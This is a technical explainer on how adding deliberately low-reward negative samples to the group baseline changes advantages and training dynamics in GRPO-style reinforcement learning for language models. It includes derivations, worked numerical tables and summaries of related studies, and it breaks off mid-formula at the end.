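# Negative samples in the reward baseline of group-based policy gradients for language models

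## Group baselines and advantages

Group-based policy gradients are reinforcement-learning methods for training language models. The model answers one prompt several times, a scoring rule gives each response a reward, and the training step makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Some researchers put a deliberately poor or out-of-place response into the group. This negative sample lowers the average, which changes how training adjusts the probability of every other response.

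In *CRPO*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train role-playing models on groups that include a response generated without the character description, to keep the models from sliding back into a generic style. For example, a model learning to speak as a bad-tempered ship's cook might respond six times in character, with varying success, to a user who asks what to make for dinner. The same model then responds once more without the description of the cook in its instructions, and gives a polite list of dinner ideas, as any chat assistant would. This seventh response scores badly because the reward measures fit with the character. It lowers the group's average, so a middling imitation of the cook that was just below the average of the six may be above the average of the seven.

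What the seventh response does to the model depends on how the training rule turns rewards into changes of probability.

### From reward to update

A language model defines a probability for every possible response to a prompt. Reinforcement learning calls the model in this role a policy. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $R(x,y)$ for the reward. Training tries to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, whose gradient has a convenient form:

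$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more likely. The algorithm samples a response, finds that direction, and steps along it in proportion to the reward. Its plain version is called REINFORCE. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives the policy gradient formula from the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns a sum over all possible responses into an average over sampled ones.

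Using raw rewards makes this estimate very noisy. If every reward lies between 10 and 11, each update strongly pushes up the probability of the sampled response, good or bad. Better responses get only a slightly larger push, and it takes many samples for that difference to show. To reduce the noise, policy gradient methods subtract a number $b$, the baseline, from the reward $R$. They then use the difference $R-b$, called the advantage, in place of $R$. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

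The subtraction leaves the expected gradient alone, because the term it introduces averages out to nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Response probabilities always sum to one, so no parameter change can raise them all. This is why subtracting a baseline leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, provided that the baseline does not depend on the response whose reward it is subtracted from and that the response is sampled from the policy itself. Both conditions matter for negative samples.

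### Three ways to take a baseline from a group

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm for reinforcement learning on language models, gets its baseline from a second network that learns to predict rewards and is usually about as large as the policy. Group methods replace this network by sampling $G$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_G$ to one prompt and computing the baseline from their rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$.

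REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each response with the average of the others:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

Leaving out $R_i$ keeps the baseline independent of response $i$, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) found that RLOO did better than PPO across the models and datasets it tested for learning from human preferences.

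Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac1G\sum_{j}R_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_j(R_j-\mu)^2}$$

Every token of response $i$ receives the same $A_i$. Many implementations add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero.

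Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), drops the division by $\sigma$ and keeps $R_i-\mu$. This equals $\frac{G-1}{G}$ times the RLOO advantage, so including the response's own reward in the mean only changes the scale, despite the apparent breach of the independence condition. The learning rate can absorb this constant, but it can't absorb division by $\sigma$, which varies from prompt to prompt.

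A group of four responses, three correct and one incorrect, illustrates all three rules. Correct responses get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones get 0, so the mean is 0.75. The squared deviation is 0.0625 for each correct response and 0.5625 for the incorrect one. These average 0.1875, and the square root gives the standard deviation, $\sigma\approx0.433$.

| Response | Reward | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
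|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three correct ones | 1 | +0.333 | +0.250 | +0.577 |
| The incorrect one | 0 | −1.000 | −0.750 | −1.732 |

Each column sums to zero if we count the top row three times, once for each success. This holds for any group, because deviations from a mean sum to zero and dividing them all by the same number doesn't change that. The downward push from the single failure therefore equals the combined upward push from the three successes.

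(Some code divides by $G-1$ rather than $G$ inside the square root. Here that would make $\sigma$ exactly 0.5 and the advantages +0.5 and −1.5. Published figures follow both conventions, so small mismatches between papers often mean nothing.)

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, put the whole update for such a group into one line. If $\bar s_+$ is the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the correct responses and $\bar s_-$ the average over the incorrect ones, the GRPO step is

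$$g=\frac1G\sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

with $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ when $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct. Dr. GRPO gives $\sigma^2(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$. Both rules move the policy from the failures towards the successes, and they differ in how far.

GRPO gives lopsided groups more relative weight than Dr. GRPO does, but it still takes a larger step on an evenly split group. This bears on a common complaint about GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that the small $\sigma$ of a group split seven to one inflates the advantages, so that nearly decided prompts dominate contested ones. The odd one out does get an advantage of about 2.65 in absolute value, against 1 for every response in an even split of eight. But the coefficient on the full step is only 0.33, against 0.5 for the even split.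 Under Dr. GRPO, the coefficients would be 0.11 and 0.25. The extra relative weight isn't obviously a fault. Lambert notes that the model may have most to learn from a hard question with one success among many failures, and not dividing by $\sigma$ weakens that signal.

Dividing by the standard deviation has another effect, which matters more when rewards can take intermediate values. If four poor imitations of the ship's cook get rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, their GRPO advantages are −0.577, −0.577, −0.577 and +1.732. These have the same magnitudes as the advantages in the right-or-wrong example, although the gap between the rewards is a tenth the size. The formula compares each response only with its own group, so the least bad response in a bad group gets a strong push upwards.

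### Clipping and the KL penalty

Sampling responses is expensive, so training often takes several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that produced the responses. GRPO deals with this by taking over PPO's clipped objective, which training maximises:

$$\mathcal J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big)\right]$$

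$$\rho_{i,t}=\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})$$

The expectation is over prompts $x$ and groups of responses sampled from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that produced the batch. Response $i$ has $|y_i|$ tokens, $y_{i,t}$ is its token at position $t$, and $h_{i,t}$ is the prompt $x$ followed by $y_{i,<t}$, the tokens before that position. The importance ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The function $\mathrm{clip}$ restricts this ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The coefficient $\beta$ weights the KL penalty, which measures how far the current policy is from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

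On the first step every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. On later steps, the minimum removes the gradient for a token whose probability has already moved far enough in the direction its advantage favors. For a positive advantage the gradient vanishes once the ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, and for a negative advantage it vanishes once the ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$. Movement in the opposite direction is not clipped, so a token with a negative advantage and a ratio far above 1 still gets pushed down, by a gradient that grows with the ratio.

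*DAPO* (2025) points out that with the usual $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token that starts at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect, while one at 0.9 has no effective ceiling. DAPO, a GRPO variant from ByteDance, therefore raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and keeps the lower limit at 0.8. How often clipping takes effect depends on the training set-up. Ahmadian and colleagues, working on human preferences, found that it affected less than 5% of the loss on average.

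The ratio corrects for a change of policy only if the policy in its denominator, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, generated the response, so the correction is wrong for responses from any other source.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The reference model is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and the penalty discourages the policy from wandering off in pursuit of reward. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it token by token as

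$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

which is zero where the two models agree and positive everywhere else, and sets $\beta$ to 0.04. RLOO conventionally charges the penalty inside the reward, before taking the baseline. *DAPO* leaves it out altogether, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move a long way from its starting point, and Lambert reports that many recent reasoning set-ups do likewise.

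Dr. GRPO also removes the factor $1/|y_i|$ from the objective. This factor gives long wrong responses a smaller penalty per token than short wrong ones, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* attributes part of the growth in response length under GRPO to this difference.

### Groups with equal rewards

If the fourth response in the worked example were correct, all four rewards would equal the mean of 1, so every deviation and every advantage would be zero. The model would learn nothing from these responses. The same happens when all four responses are wrong. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) notes that the only exception is the KL term, which still has a gradient if training includes one.

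If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the samples in a group of $G$ are all correct or all incorrect with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, that is under 1% at $p=0.5$ but 66% at $p=0.95$. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to about 216,000 mathematics problems with measured solve rates and got 44% for groups of eight.

This problem grows as training succeeds, because more prompts become easy. A group is saturated when every response in it has the same top reward. *DAPO* discards saturated groups and groups in which every response is wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Adding that step to its other changes raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. Filtering keeps the batch useful but discards every prompt the model has mastered. Adding a low-reward response to a saturated group makes the rewards vary,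 so the prompt can be kept.

### Adding a negative to the group

A response is on-policy if it comes from the current policy under the training prompt. Responses from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ also count as on-policy here, since $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is at most a few gradient steps behind the current policy. A response from any other source or prompt is off-policy, whether it comes from a person, another model, or the same model under different instructions. The polite list of dinner ideas is off-policy because the policy in training is the model *with* the cook's description in its prompt. Under that prompt the list may be very improbable, even though the same parameters produced it.

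An added negative is a low-reward response deliberately placed in the group rather than sampled in the usual way.

In statistics-only use, the negative counts towards the group's mean and standard deviation but receives no gradient, so it needs no text. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning for Anomalous Video Understanding* (2026) adds a single virtual reward of 0 to groups whose responses all agree, computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with it, and leaves it out of the loss. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, do the same with two or three zeros and call it zero-padding. *NGRPO* (2025) instead adds a virtual response with the maximum reward, so that a group of failures gets negative advantages rather than the zero advantages GRPO would give.

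In full use, the negative has a text, counts towards the group's statistics, and gets its own negative advantage, so the gradient makes that text less likely. Yang and colleagues also test this by asking the policy for deliberately incorrect solutions to a problem it always solves, and using them to fill two of the eight places in the group.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also pushes down the probability of a bad response, but it trains on pairs of a preferred response $y_+$ and a rejected response $y_-$ to the same prompt $x$. It needs no separate reward model. Its loss is $-\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\big)$, which falls as the policy $\pi_\theta$ makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, with each probability measured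 against the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Adding one response with reward 0 to the saturated group of four lowers the mean to 0.8 and raises $\sigma$ to 0.4. Each correct response now has an advantage of +0.5, and the added one has −2. Full use applies all five advantages, which sum to zero as in any group. Statistics-only use applies the four positive advantages and discards the −2, so every term left in the gradient pushes a response's probability up.

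## How a low-reward sample changes the signs of advantages

Adding a zero-reward sample to a saturated group makes every correct response's advantage positive, because their rewards all equaled the mean before. In a group with varied rewards, only responses with rewards between the old mean and the new, lower mean change sign.

### The fall in the mean

Suppose a group holds $n$ ordinary responses with mean reward $m$. Their rewards add up to $nm$. Adding $k$ negatives, each with reward $r_a$, brings the total to $nm+kr_a$ and the count to $n+k$, so the new mean is

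$$\mu'=\frac{nm+kr_a}{n+k}=m-\frac{k}{n+k}\,(m-r_a)$$

Adding $k$ negatives with reward $r_a$ to a group of $n$ responses moves the mean a fraction $k/(n+k)$ of the way from its old value to $r_a$. For example, one negative added to six responses moves it a seventh of the way. If the added rewards differ, $r_a$ is their average. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds several virtual rewards at different levels to groups whose rewards are all equal.

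Training encourages a response when its reward $R$ is above the mean. Before the addition that means $R>m$, and afterwards $R>\mu'$. A response therefore changes from discouraged to encouraged exactly when

$$\mu'<R<m$$

Responses above the old mean keep positive advantages, and responses below the new mean keep negative ones. As long as $r_a$ is below $m$, no advantage changes from positive to negative.

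Every ordinary response gets a positive advantage if the lowest ordinary reward, $R_{\min}$, is above the new mean $\mu'$. Substituting the formula for $\mu'$ gives $n(m-R_{\min})<k(R_{\min}-r_a)$. This condition is easily met when the ordinary rewards are close together and far above $r_a$, but it may require many negatives when they are spread out.

### Spread-out rewards

Six attempts at the ship's cook have rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.65. Adding one generic response with reward 0.1 lowers the mean to $4.0/7\approx0.571$. Only the response with reward 0.6 lies between the two means, so only its advantage changes sign, from negative to positive.

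| Reward | GRPO advantage, group of six | GRPO advantage, negative added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.46 | +1.32 |
| 0.8 | +0.88 | +0.92 |
| 0.7 | +0.29 | +0.52 |
| 0.6 | −0.29 | +0.11 |
| 0.5 | −0.88 | −0.29 |
| 0.4 | −1.46 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 (added) | | −1.89 |

The two worst attempts still have negative advantages, but these are closer to zero. The best attempt is now further above the mean, but its advantage is smaller because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which the added response raised from 0.171 to 0.249.

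Adding three such negatives gives the response with reward 0.5 a positive advantage. Adding six gives every original response a positive advantage, but by then half the group consists of added responses.

### Nearly equal rewards

Now suppose the six attempts are almost equally good, with rewards from 0.80 to 0.70 in steps of 0.02. Before a low-reward response is added, their GRPO advantages are the same as in the spread-out group, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. Adding a response with reward 0.1 lowers the mean from 0.75 to 0.657, which is below all six rewards, so all six advantages are positive. The last two columns show the advantages for the same group without the division.

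| Reward | GRPO, group of six | GRPO, negative added | No division, group of six | No division, negative added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | +1.46 | +0.62 | +0.050 | +0.143 |
| 0.78 | +0.88 | +0.53 | +0.030 | +0.123 |
| 0.76 | +0.29 | +0.45 | +0.010 | +0.103 |
| 0.74 | −0.29 | +0.36 | −0.010 | +0.083 |
| 0.72 | −0.88 | +0.27 | −0.030 | +0.063 |
| 0.70 | −1.46 | +0.19 | −0.050 | +0.043 |
| 0.10 (added) | | −2.43 | | −0.557 |

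Training now encourages all six. But the gap between the best and the worst has shrunk from 2.93 to 0.44, so the update says much less about which attempt was better. The new variance shows why:

$$\sigma'^2=\frac{n}{n+k}\,\sigma^2+\frac{nk}{(n+k)^2}\,(m-r_a)^2$$

The first term comes from differences among the ordinary responses and the second from their distance to the negative sample. Here the terms are 0.0010 and 0.0517, so the second accounts for 98% of the variance. The standard deviation grows from 0.034 to 0.230, which shrinks every difference in advantage among the six ordinary responses by a factor of 6.7. In the spread-out group the factor is only about 1.5.

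The compression has a limit. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, take a group of fixed rewards and move one of them further and further away. If the group has $N$ members and the outlier is low, the advantages approach

$$A_{\text{outlier}}\to-\sqrt{N-1},\qquad A_{\text{other}}\to+\frac{1}{\sqrt{N-1}}$$

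As the negative's distance from the other responses grows relative to the spread among them, the differences among the others' advantages vanish. For seven responses, the advantages approach −2.45 for the negative and +0.41 for each of the others. The tight group is close to these limits, with −2.43 for the negative and an average of +0.40 for the rest, even though a reward of 0.1 isn't extreme in itself. If the others' rewards are exactly equal, the advantages are at the limit however small the negative's distance is. For example, adding a response with zero reward to the saturated group of four gives advantages of −2 for that response and +0.5 for each of the others.

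(Code that divides by $N-1$ inside the standard deviation has slightly smaller limits, $-(N-1)/\sqrt N$ and $1/\sqrt N$. For seven responses these are −2.27 and +0.38.)

Li and colleagues also measured the effect on 5,000 saved groups of 16 responses scored by a learned reward model. They shifted one reward at a time by as much as 16 standard deviations of the overall reward distribution. The strongest shift inflated the group's scale 28-fold and left 3.5% of the original contrast among the other responses. A modified advantage that limits how much any single reward can count preserved 52% of it. The shifted rewards represented occasional scoring errors, whereas an added negative puts an outlier, usually a milder one, into every group that receives it.

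The lost contrast isn't always worth keeping, though. A gap of 0.02 between two attempts at the cook may be only noise in the judge's scores, and ordinary GRPO magnifies it until it looks like a real difference in quality. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes the same problem in recommender training, where the reward is the share of people who named a recommended item. If one list in a group matches an item that only one person out of 40 named, the group's standard deviation is tiny, so the match gets the same advantage as a match on an item that all 40 named. One such run on a three-billion-parameter model diverged after about 850 steps. Another model trained stably once the method also controlled response length, so *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* treats the amplification as a worst case. Compressing small reward differences helps when they are mostly noise,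 but when the judge is reliable, the model loses information about how to get from a good imitation to a very good one.

### Leaving out the division

Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but it uses the same baseline as GRPO, so the same responses change sign. Adding the negative sample raises each of the six advantages in the tight group by 0.093, and the gap between the highest and lowest of them stays at 0.10.

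GRPO's division by $\sigma'$ doesn't make the ranking within this group any clearer. It scales every advantage equally, so the best attempt still gets 3.3 times the push of the worst. With or without the division, the upward push that the attempts share is also large compared with the differences between them.

Adding the negative changes how much the differences in this group count relative to those for other prompts. Ordinary GRPO gives the tight group and the spread-out group the same gap of 2.93. Without division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.50, a ratio of five. With the negative added, GRPO's gaps are 0.44 and 2.01, a ratio of 4.6. The same distant negative dominates both standard deviations, so GRPO divides both groups by nearly the same number. The result is close to Dr. GRPO with a different learning rate. Adding a very low-reward response to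 every group therefore removes much of the per-prompt rescaling that distinguishes GRPO.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

When the only rewards are 1 and 0, the GRPO advantages depend only on the numbers of correct and incorrect responses, $n_+$ and $n_-$:

$$A_+=\sqrt{\frac{n_-}{n_+}},\qquad A_-=-\sqrt{\frac{n_+}{n_-}}$$

With two-valued rewards, an added failure raises $n_-$ by one but never turns a negative advantage positive, because the mean reward stays between 0 and 1. For example, in a group of eight with seven correct responses, each correct response has an advantage of +0.38 and the failure has −2.65. Adding another failure changes these to +0.53 and −1.87, so the policy's own failure is still penalized, but less. The only exception to signs staying the same is a saturated group, where every response is correct and an added failure raises their advantages from zero to positive.

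A large $A_+$ can cause problems. One correct answer among 16 gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}\approx3.87$, while each correct answer in an evenly split group gets 1. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, object that the lone correct answer may be a lucky guess. On a four-option question, blind guessing would produce four correct answers in 16 on average, so one correct answer is poor evidence of reasoning. Adding a failure to the group would raise the correct answer's advantage to 4.

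The proposed alternative, SignBalance, gives every correct response an advantage of +1 and every incorrect one $-n_+/n_-$. On a model with half a billion parameters, it raised the average over eight mathematics benchmarks from 34.2 to 36.6. Scores on the multiple-choice test SAT-Math rose from 65.6 to 71.9, while scores on the free-form MATH-500 fell from 56.6 to 53.6. With three billion parameters, the average gain over GRPO was about one point. This pattern fits the guessing explanation, but SignBalance also changes the relative weight of prompts. Its two values are GRPO's multiplied by $\sqrt{n_+/n_-}$, so for any one prompt the first update changes in size but not direction. This shifts weight from prompts with few successes to easy prompts. For example, a single failure among 15 successes gets −15, compared with −3.87 under GRPO.

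A method can also leave an added negative out of the group's statistics. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) trains against responses produced with the relevant evidence removed. It computes their advantages from the ordinary group alone and caps their magnitude at 1. If seven of the eight ordinary responses are correct, such a negative gets an advantage of −0.38, whereas it would get −1.87 as a ninth member of the group. The ordinary responses keep their original advantages, so training against the negative doesn't change their signs.

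### When the newly encouraged response is bad

In the spread-out group, the response at 0.6 was worse than the policy's average attempt, but training reinforced it because of the added negative. This does little harm if the response portrays a recognisable cook with a few flat lines, but it teaches the model a fault if the cook forgets halfway through that he is on a ship. The advantages are the same in either case because they depend only on differences between rewards. Subtracting 0.6 from all seven rewards in the tight group would leave every advantage unchanged, even though the six attempts might then all be failures.

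Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, treats such sign changes as errors. In small groups, one unusual reward can move the mean enough to reverse the signs of other responses' advantages. When Kim randomly reversed 5% of the signs during training on grade-school mathematics, accuracy fell by about 4%. An added negative has a milder effect. It only switches responses from discouraged to encouraged, starting with those nearest the old mean, so Kim's figure doesn't directly apply.

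Kim's remedy is to use the median as the baseline. With two responses per prompt, plus one extra to define the median, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 83.5%. With eight, the gain was under 0.1 points. A median baseline would also cancel most of an added negative's intended effect. With its negative included, the tight group has a median of 0.74, so training would still discourage the responses at 0.72 and 0.70. The median is also a poor fit for right-or-wrong rewards. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that with a median baseline, the model learns only from successes on prompts it solves less than half the time, and only from failures on the rest.

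A fixed standard of correctness deals with the problem more directly. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, note that GRPO can reinforce a failure because it is less bad than the rest of its group. They trained a model to judge pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, by giving each a confidence score. The reward is 1 or 0.5 if the model prefers the right answer, −1 if it ties them or mildly prefers the wrong one, and −2 if it strongly prefers the wrong one. In one example, the model preferred the wrong answer and got −1, but the group's mean was −1.125, so the judgement's advantage before scaling was +0.125. Seven rewards of −1 and one of −2 would produce this mean. The single −2 would then make training encourage the seven other wrong judgements, just as an added negative would. In a representative batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of all responses were failures with positive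 advantages.

CoRPO prevents this by putting a floor under the baseline:

$$b=\max(R_{\text{min-correct}},\,b_{\text{mean}})$$

Here $b_{\text{mean}}$ is the group's mean reward, and $R_{\text{min-correct}}$, the floor, is the lowest reward that counts as correct, which is 0 in these experiments. While the mean is below the floor, training compares every response with the floor, so every failure gets a negative advantage. In the example above, the advantage changes from +0.125 to −1. Once the mean rises above the floor, CoRPO works like GRPO and compares correct responses with each other. The share of samples that used the group's mean as their baseline rose from about 30% early in training to about 80% later.

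Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on coding and mathematics and tested each model on both subjects. The table gives the average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem and, in brackets, the share of problems solved at least once.

| Training and test subjects | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, tested on coding | 67.1% (87.8%) | 65.5% (87.2%) |
| Coding, tested on mathematics | 60.2% (88.8%) | 61.7% (90.1%) |
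| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | 63.0% (89.3%) | 61.5% (88.4%) |
| Mathematics, tested on coding | 47.0% (83.4%) | 47.2% (83.9%) |

Models trained with CoRPO did slightly worse on the subject they were trained on and slightly better on the other. Garg and colleagues take this as a sign of more transferable reasoning, but the differences are small. The mathematics test has 157 problems and the coding test 196, so the gains in problems solved at least once are about two problems in mathematics and one in coding. The experiments provide stronger evidence that GRPO often reinforces failures than they do for how much this lowers performance.

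GRPO can also discourage correct samples. In theorem proving, for example, a reward that combines correctness with brevity can put a correct but long proof below the group's mean. Adding a negative sample might fix this by lowering the mean. Until the model solves a prompt often enough, *GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the sign of the advantage from the proof checker alone and uses the other rewards only for its size. Its model solved 31 problems from the Putnam competition, compared with 24 for GRPO with the same combined reward and 27 for GRPO with correctness alone. The data for the GRPO runs contained a smaller share of hard problems, so the comparison isn't fully controlled.

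A floor like CoRPO's would work with an added negative, which could then change the sign only of a response that was already good enough. If the judge's lowest acceptable score for the cook were 0.65, the baseline in the spread-out group would stay at 0.65 and the response at 0.6 would remain discouraged. If it were 0.5, the baseline would fall to 0.571 as before, and the 0.6 response's advantage would become positive. But someone has to choose the threshold. A proof checker or a set of test cases supplies a natural one, whereas a judge scoring how much a reply sounds like a bad-tempered cook does not.

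## What a lower baseline does on its own

Adding one low-reward response to the tight group makes training encourage all six attempts. Under statistics-only use, where the added response gets no gradient itself, this change cancels out over many groups. If the samples are fresh and training doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the average update points in exactly the same direction as before.

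### Why the average update keeps its direction

As in any policy gradient, the level of the baseline doesn't affect the expected update if the responses come from the current policy and the baseline doesn't depend on the response whose reward it is subtracted from.

A group mean isn't quite independent in this way, because it includes the response's own reward. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), which trains models to write GPU code, derives the cost: the expected gradient shrinks by a factor of $1-\frac1n$ for a group of $n$. To see what an added negative does to this factor, it helps to write each advantage as a set of comparisons, much as *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) does for ordinary groups. With one added reward $r_a$,

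$$R_i-\mu'=\frac{1}{n+1}\Big[\sum_{j\neq i}(R_i-R_j)+(R_i-r_a)\Big]$$

Now multiply by $s_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ and average over samples. The term $R_is_i$ averages to the true gradient $\nabla J$. The terms $R_js_i$ and $r_as_i$ average to zero, because neither reward depends on $y_i$. So each of the $n-1$ comparisons with other responses contributes $\nabla J$, and so does the comparison with the negative:

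$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac1n\sum_i(R_i-\mu')\,s_i\Big]=\frac{n}{n+1}\,\nabla J\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\frac{n-1}{n}\,\nabla J$$

For six responses the factor rises from 0.833 to 0.857. The average step gets about 3% longer, which a slightly higher learning rate would also achieve. The added reward $r_a$ has dropped out, so a reward of −100 would have the same expected effect as 0.1. (Code that divides the sum by $n+1$ instead of $n$ shortens the step to 0.735, again without turning it.)

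Lowering the baseline can turn a response's advantage from negative to positive without changing the average update. It adds the same amount to the advantage of every sampled response. Raising one response's probability lowers the others', so each response gains when it is sampled and loses when another is. Likely responses gain more often but by less each time, and on average the gains and losses cancel.

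### Two equally good answers

The average is a poor guide to a single training run. Suppose a policy has two possible answers to a prompt, A and B, and both earn a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The policy gives A with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is its only parameter, and starts at $p=0.5$. With a baseline of 1, every advantage is zero and the policy does not change.

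With a baseline of 0, every sampled answer has an advantage of 1. At a learning rate of 1, sampling A raises $\theta$ by $1-p$ and sampling B lowers it by $p$. The expected change is still zero:

$$p\,(1-p)-(1-p)\,p=0$$

But if the first sample is A, $p$ rises to 0.62, which makes another A more likely. A second A raises $p$ to 0.71, and five in a row raise it to 0.83. About 27% of runs sample the same answer in each of the first five steps, compared with 6% if $p$ had stayed at 0.5. These runs are split evenly between A and B. As a run drifts further toward one answer, it becomes less likely to sample the other answer, which could bring it back.

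The same thing happens in a group. If six responses to this prompt include four As and two Bs, ordinary GRPO makes no update, because all six rewards are equal. Adding a reward of zero to the group statistics gives every response a positive advantage, and the policy moves towards A only because A was sampled more often.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this behavior committal, meaning that a low baseline makes the policy repeat whatever it has just done. They studied it in bandits, which are problems with a few possible actions and no prompt. To rule out noise as the explanation, they compared two baselines, one above and one below the minimum-variance baseline by the same amount, so that the gradients were equally noisy. The three actions had rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. With the lower baseline, the policy quickly settled on one action, sometimes the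 second best. With the higher one, all 15 runs found the best action, though it could take longer.

In a simpler test with two actions, which earned rewards of 1 and 0, Chung and colleagues set the baseline to −1, so training encouraged even the action that earned 0. Between 5% and 22% of runs got stuck on that action, depending on the step size. These experiments used the natural policy gradient, which takes larger steps for improbable actions. Chung and colleagues proved that with the ordinary gradient the policy eventually reaches the better action, but in practice it could still stay near the worse one for a long time.

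*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) explains why a good baseline prevents this. Suppose the baseline is the policy's expected reward. As the policy grows certain of one action, its expected reward approaches that action's reward, so the action's advantage shrinks toward zero and the updates stop reinforcing it. The probability of choosing any other action then shrinks no faster than $1/t$ after $t$ steps, which is slow enough that the policy keeps trying every action. Without a baseline, the reinforcement stays constant, and the probability of the other actions can vanish before the policy has tried them enough. Mei and colleagues proved that the natural policy gradient always finds the best action with this baseline and can fail without one. The variance of the updates is unbounded in both cases, so lower variance can't be the reason. Convergence can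 still be slow. In one simulation with very noisy rewards, a policy that started out strongly favoring the second-best action took about eight million steps to escape.

An ordinary group mean is also self-limiting, because advantages disappear once all responses earn the same reward. Adding a negative sample to the group removes this limit, because the policy's responses stay above the lowered mean however uniform they become, and training keeps reinforcing them.

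It is less clear how much this matters for a language model. Larger groups and batches average out more of the sampling noise, and the bandit results don't cover models that share parameters across thousands of prompts. But the drift is not unique to bandits. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) models GRPO's choice among several correct solutions and finds that sampling noise alone moves the policy towards a few of them. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares the process to Pólya's urn, where each draw adds another ball of the drawn color. Under ordinary GRPO, the drift pauses whenever a group is saturated. Adding a low reward to the baseline lets it continue on prompts the model has already mastered.

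### Stale samples, clipping and length

If the responses come from an older version of the policy, the level of the baseline starts to matter even on average. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study a rule they call AsymRE, which steps along

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r(y)-V)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

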